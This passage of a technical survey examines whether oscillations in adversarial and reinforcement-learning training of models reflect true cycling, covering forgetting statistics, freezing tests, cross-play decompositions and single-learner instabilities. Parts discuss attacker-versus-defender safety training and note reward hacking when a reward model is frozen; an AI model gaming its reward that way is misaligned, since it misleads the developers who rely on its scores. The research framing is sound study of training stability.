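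$$x_t\approx R\cos(\omega t),\qquad y_t\approx -R\sqrt{\eta_2/\eta_1}\,\sin(\omega t),\qquad \omega=\sigma\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}.$$

Both players therefore return near earlier positions every $2\pi/\omega$ steps. For a language model, the thing to check is whether its *behaviour* returns, because many different settings of the weights produce the same responses. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, define a statistic for safety training that can serve this purpose:

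$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(a)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(a)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that succeeded at step $t_0$, and $\mathrm{ASR}_t(a)$ is the probability that attack $a$ succeeds against the defender from step $t$. A clearly positive $F$ means that the defender has become more vulnerable to old attacks. In a cycle, $F$ first falls below zero as the defender adapts, then rises again. For an attack saved an eighth of a turn after the start of the one-number game, $F$ is positive for only a quarter of each turn, so a single late measurement could easily miss the cycle.

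The measurement also needs fresh attempts at step $t_0$. If the developer reuses the attempts that put the attacks into the set, the initial success rate is 100% by construction and $F$ can never be positive. The attacks should come from a fixed archive. Yu and colleagues train their defender on a pool of old attacks and drop those that no longer seem dangerous. Under their default settings, assuming each replay counts as one trial, a newly added attack leaves the pool if it fails in both of the next two rounds. This saves computation but removes the attacks whose return would reveal a cycle.

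In the formula, the two players' strategies are also a quarter-period apart, so each changes fastest when the other is at an extreme. Damping shifts this gap slightly, from 90° to 84° when σ = 1 and the policy has a penalty of τ = 0.2. The lag doesn't appear in the players' rewards, because in a zero-sum game one player's reward is always the negative of the other's.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found this lag in simulated robots that had to keep an average cost below a limit. The cost and the safety multiplier oscillated throughout training, 90° out of phase. But the multiplier would lag the cost even if something else made the cost oscillate, because it adds up past violations of the limit, and the running sum of any regular wave lags the wave by a quarter-period. To show that the two drive each other, one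 must also show that the cost responds to the multiplier.

Changing a step size is a more direct test for cycling. If the adversary's step is made four times as large, the period of a cycle should halve, while swings that come from the policy alone should keep their period. The prediction is less exact for Adam, a common optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent size, because the period then also depends on how wide the swings are.

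The most direct test for cycling is to freeze one player, which a developer can do from any checkpoint in the middle of a swing. The other player then stops circling. Against a fixed $y$, the policy moves steadily in one direction, or settles at $\sigma y/\tau$ if it has a penalty. Swings that continue against a frozen opponent must have a cause other than cycling.

A mixture of checkpoints should also be harder to exploit than the last checkpoint. This is weak evidence by itself, since mixing helps whenever checkpoints have different weaknesses. The way the advantage changes with the length of the mixture says more. For small, equal steps, the average position over $T$ steps lies at a distance of

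$$R\,\frac{2\,|\sin(\omega T/2)|}{\omega T}$$

from equilibrium. That is 64% of $R$ after half a turn, zero after a full turn and 21% of $R$ after one and a half turns. Averaging away noise would give a steady improvement without these dips.

Researchers can also detect rotation before training completes a full cycle. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) examine the matrix describing how both players' gradients change with their parameters. Eigenvalues with imaginary parts indicate rotation, as in the one-number game. They also measure whether the gradients point along or across the straight line from the starting parameters to the final ones. They found significant rotation in image generators, including when trained on photographs, although training still reached stable points. A single learner that follows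 the plain gradient of one loss can't rotate this way, because the corresponding eigenvalues are always real.

### Splitting cross-play results into a ranking and a remainder

Cross-play can reveal a cycle that win rates against one opponent would miss. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained networks splits into a part that follows a ranking and a cyclic part. For $n$ saved players, let $A_{ij}$ be the probability that $i$ beats $j$, minus ½. The split is then

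$$r_i=\frac1n\sum_j A_{ij},\qquad A_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+C_{ij}.$$

The rating $r_i$ is player $i$'s average result. Every row of the remainder $C$ sums to zero, so each player's wins in $C$ balance its losses.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example involving three Go programs. Their average results give ratings of 0.033 for a version of AlphaGo with a value network, 0.100 for a version with a policy network, and −0.133 for Zen.

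| Match | Win rate of first player | Win rate minus ½ | Ranking part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 0.200 | −0.067 | 0.267 |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 0.100 | −0.167 | 0.267 |

With three players, the remainder is a single number, one third of the sum of the results around the loop. Here the ranking alone would predict the wrong winner in two of the three matches. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the results, so we can say that the remainder accounts for 71% of the total. (The split often uses log-odds instead of win rates, which makes the remainder zero if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. That isn't possible here because one win rate is 100%.)

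A remainder does not always mean a cycle. Suppose three checkpoints from one run improve steadily, but the judge picks the wrong winner 10% of the time. Each checkpoint then beats every earlier one in 90% of matches. The results form a perfect ranking, yet the split leaves a remainder of 11% because the third checkpoint doesn't beat the first by more than it beats the second. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games often have a consistent order but margins that are not additive. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) constructs a game that has no cycles, yet a related split of it produces only cyclic parts. Establishing a cycle requires finding players that beat each other in a loop.

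A cycling run can just as easily be mistaken for steady improvement. In the simplest cyclic game that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, players are points in a disc, and the payoff between two players on the same circle is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. A policy that trains against itself in this game keeps circling. It beats its versions from the last half-turn and loses to those from the half-turn before. Three checkpoints 120° apart form a pure cycle, with a remainder of 100%, but if they are 60° apart, each beats every earlier one equally often, as with the steady improver. The two runs can therefore produce identical tables, and we can't tell them apart from three checkpoints alone. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise warn that a player that seems dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has tested.

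Noise alone can also produce a large cyclic part. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), the split is unique and the cyclic part of a table of $m$ players contains $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ independent numbers. The ranking contains only $m-1$. If all players are equally strong and their results differ only by chance, the cyclic part makes up on average $(m-2)/m$ of the total, which is 80% for ten checkpoints. A large share is therefore not enough to show cycling, and the cyclic part must be large compared with the sampling error.

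Attackers and defenders have different roles, so their results form a table with attackers as rows and defenders as columns. Balduzzi and colleagues split such tables into the average effects of each row and column and a remainder. If the remainder is zero, the same attacker is best against every defender, so the results contain no cycle. In the one-number game with equal, small steps, the remainder accounts for the whole table when the table covers a full turn of the cycle, but only about 10% of it when the table covers the first quarter-turn.

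### Instabilities with only one learner

Training curves can oscillate without an adversary, so oscillation alone is not evidence of a game. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a fixed answer checker, fixed settings and no adversary. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, moved between 1.0 and 1.6 in later training without a lasting rise or fall. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28% to 58% over 4,000 steps. Sampling noise is a likely cause of the oscillation, since each step used only 256 problems and the step size never shrank. When noise keeps disturbing a curve and training pulls it back, the curve rises and falls with no fixed period.

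A single learner can oscillate more regularly if its steps are too large. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that gradient descent on a small transformer stays at the "edge of stability" over a hundredfold range of step sizes. At this edge, each step in the most sharply curved directions lands about as far past the minimum as it started from it. The parameters therefore switch sides almost every step, whereas a full turn of the one-number game takes 63 steps at ησ = 0.1. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, can produce slower oscillations. With the common setting of 0.9, these shrink by about 5% a step on a simple curved loss, so they would die out unless noise renewed them.

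Unlike cycling, other training failures move in one direction. In entropy collapse, for example, the policy's responses lose their variety. He et al. caused this by adding a penalty for very long answers. Entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and AIME accuracy levelled off at 50% instead of 55%.

Rewards can also collapse suddenly and never recover, as in some runs described in *Ring-lite* (Ling Team, 2025). In both model designs the team tried, models trained for more epochs on worked solutions before reinforcement learning had lower entropy and collapsed sooner. Response lengths also varied widely from step to step, which caused gradient spikes. The team made training more stable by fixing the number of tokens in each update and starting reinforcement learning from a checkpoint with higher entropy. But starting from too early a checkpoint lowered the final scores. After reinforcement learning,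 a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37% on four benchmarks if it had trained on the solutions for one epoch, 54% for three and 51% for nine.

Rewards for brevity can cause a similar collapse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a bonus for short correct answers. In three runs, the length of wrong answers also affected the reward, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and all three collapsed. Even at 0.01, accuracy fell from 89% to 66% between steps 200 and 1,200, while the average response shrank from about 4,700 tokens to 900. When the length of wrong answers did not affect the reward, one of two runs collapsed.

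Their explanation is that training compares each answer with others to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, they differ mainly in length, and the division cancels the weight on length, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as 0.10. They say the resulting updates grow without limit when the lengths are nearly equal. The effect of each extra token does grow without limit, but in a group of 16 no rescaled reward can exceed about 3.9.

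The cause is less certain than this account suggests. The formula printed for these runs penalises short wrong answers most, but the explanation depends on long ones being penalised most. The same division also magnifies the brevity bonus when all the answers are correct, and all five runs had that bonus. If every run had been equally likely to collapse, there would still have been a 40% chance that the only survivor was one of the two runs without the extra term. The comparison of 11 reward designs supports the account better, since designs with continuous length penalties on wrong answers consistently collapsed.

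Nearly tied rewards can make a policy jump between responses. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that the best policy can change abruptly after a tiny change in the reward, and that an entropy bonus makes the change gradual but the behaviour more random. A KL penalty has a similar effect. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and the first response's reward minus the second's changes from 0.01 to −0.01. Without a penalty, the first response's probability drops from 100% to zero. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.005 it drops from 88% to 12%, and with τ = 0.1 only from 52% to 48%.

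If a developer keeps retraining the reward model, small random errors in its scores can make the policy switch back and forth. This can closely resemble cycling because the policy returns to earlier behaviour. Freezing the reward model would stop the switching, as it would stop cycling. The two differ in timing, because switches caused by random errors have no regular period.

DPO can also make the preferred responses less likely, although its data never change. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while both lose probability to a third. For example, suppose the probabilities of a preferred, a rejected and a third response are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{2\theta}$ and 1. At θ = 0, each has a probability of 33%. DPO lowers θ to widen the gap, and at θ = −1 the probabilities are 24%, 9% and 67%. The policy drifts steadily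 towards the third response, which was never compared with the others, while the loss keeps falling.

### Which explanation fits the reported instabilities

Rotation fits best in the robot experiments of Stooke and colleagues. The swings shrank when they made the multiplier respond also to the latest change in cost, which works much like the optimistic update. But a controller can also suppress disturbances it did not cause, so freezing the multiplier would be a cleaner test of whether it drives the swings. In the language-model run of Li, Ju and Shroff, large multiplier steps are a plausible cause of the plain method's poor result, but final scores can't confirm this.

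In safety training, the dips in GPT-Red's success are better explained by new attacks and defences appearing in succession than by cycling. Reward pressure explains why attacks become alike, since Tava found that they also did so against a frozen defender. Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained alone were more likely to produce similar attacks, and did worse against defenders they had not trained with.

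The forgetting that Yu and colleagues describe is harder to classify. A defender may forget old attacks because updates against new ones overwrite shared parameters. In a true cycle, the attacker would also return to the old attacks, and the defender's resistance to them would fall and recover more than once. Testing the defender against a fixed archive of attacks throughout a long run would distinguish the two.

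*CHASE* (2026) interprets shrinking gains over three rounds as convergence. The average harm score on five held-out attacks fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115. Three rounds are too few to rule out a slow cycle. The attacker's trend also depends on the measure, since its raw success rate rose from 51% to 76% while a score that also reflects the quality of the harmful answers fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

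In other cases, the evidence suggests a cause other than cycling or is too limited to judge. Sampling noise can explain erratic group weights. Competing policies have cycled in simulations based on HelpSteer, but the language-model runs were short or lacked the matches needed to detect cycling. When the reward model is updated against the policy, reward hacking and entropy collapse explain the clearest failures.

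In the table, "not tested" means that no experiment described so far measured the sign. The evidence on safety multipliers comes from simulated robots, not language models.

| Training scheme | Return to earlier versions | Quarter-period lag | Period follows step sizes | Freezing stops the swings | Mixture beats last version | Cycle in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group weights | Tested and absent: two countries' weights rose and three fell | Not tested: no timing of weights against losses | Not tested: no periods measured | Not tested: fixed weights compared only on final results | Not tested: only single policies scored | Not tested: no matches between saved versions |
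| Safety multipliers | Observed: cost kept swinging in the runs of Stooke and colleagues | Observed: cost and multiplier were 90° apart | Not tested: the prediction comes from equations | Not tested: a new update rule damped the swings | Not tested: only single policies scored | Not tested: no matches between saved versions |
| Competing policies | Observed in simulation only: HelpSteer preferences | Not tested: one policy usually plays both sides | Not tested: only the size of swings measured | Not tested: no swings to stop when Wang and colleagues froze the opponent | Not tested: only single checkpoints scored | Not tested: only different methods met |
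| Attacker and defender | Observed in defenders by Yu and colleagues; tested and absent in the attackers of Wallace and colleagues | Not tested: only success rates compared | Not tested: Tava halved a step size but measured narrowing | Tested and absent: attacks also narrowed against a frozen defender | Not tested: pools of opponents served only for training | Tested and absent: later attackers did better against almost every saved defender |
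| Reward model against policy | Tested and absent: the true score rose for three rounds in Wolf and colleagues' runs | Not tested: no timing of the two players' changes | Not tested: no periods measured | Tested and absent: freezing Hong and colleagues' reward model led to reward hacking | Tested and absent for reward models: averaging old and new ones did not help | Not tested: no full table of saved versions |
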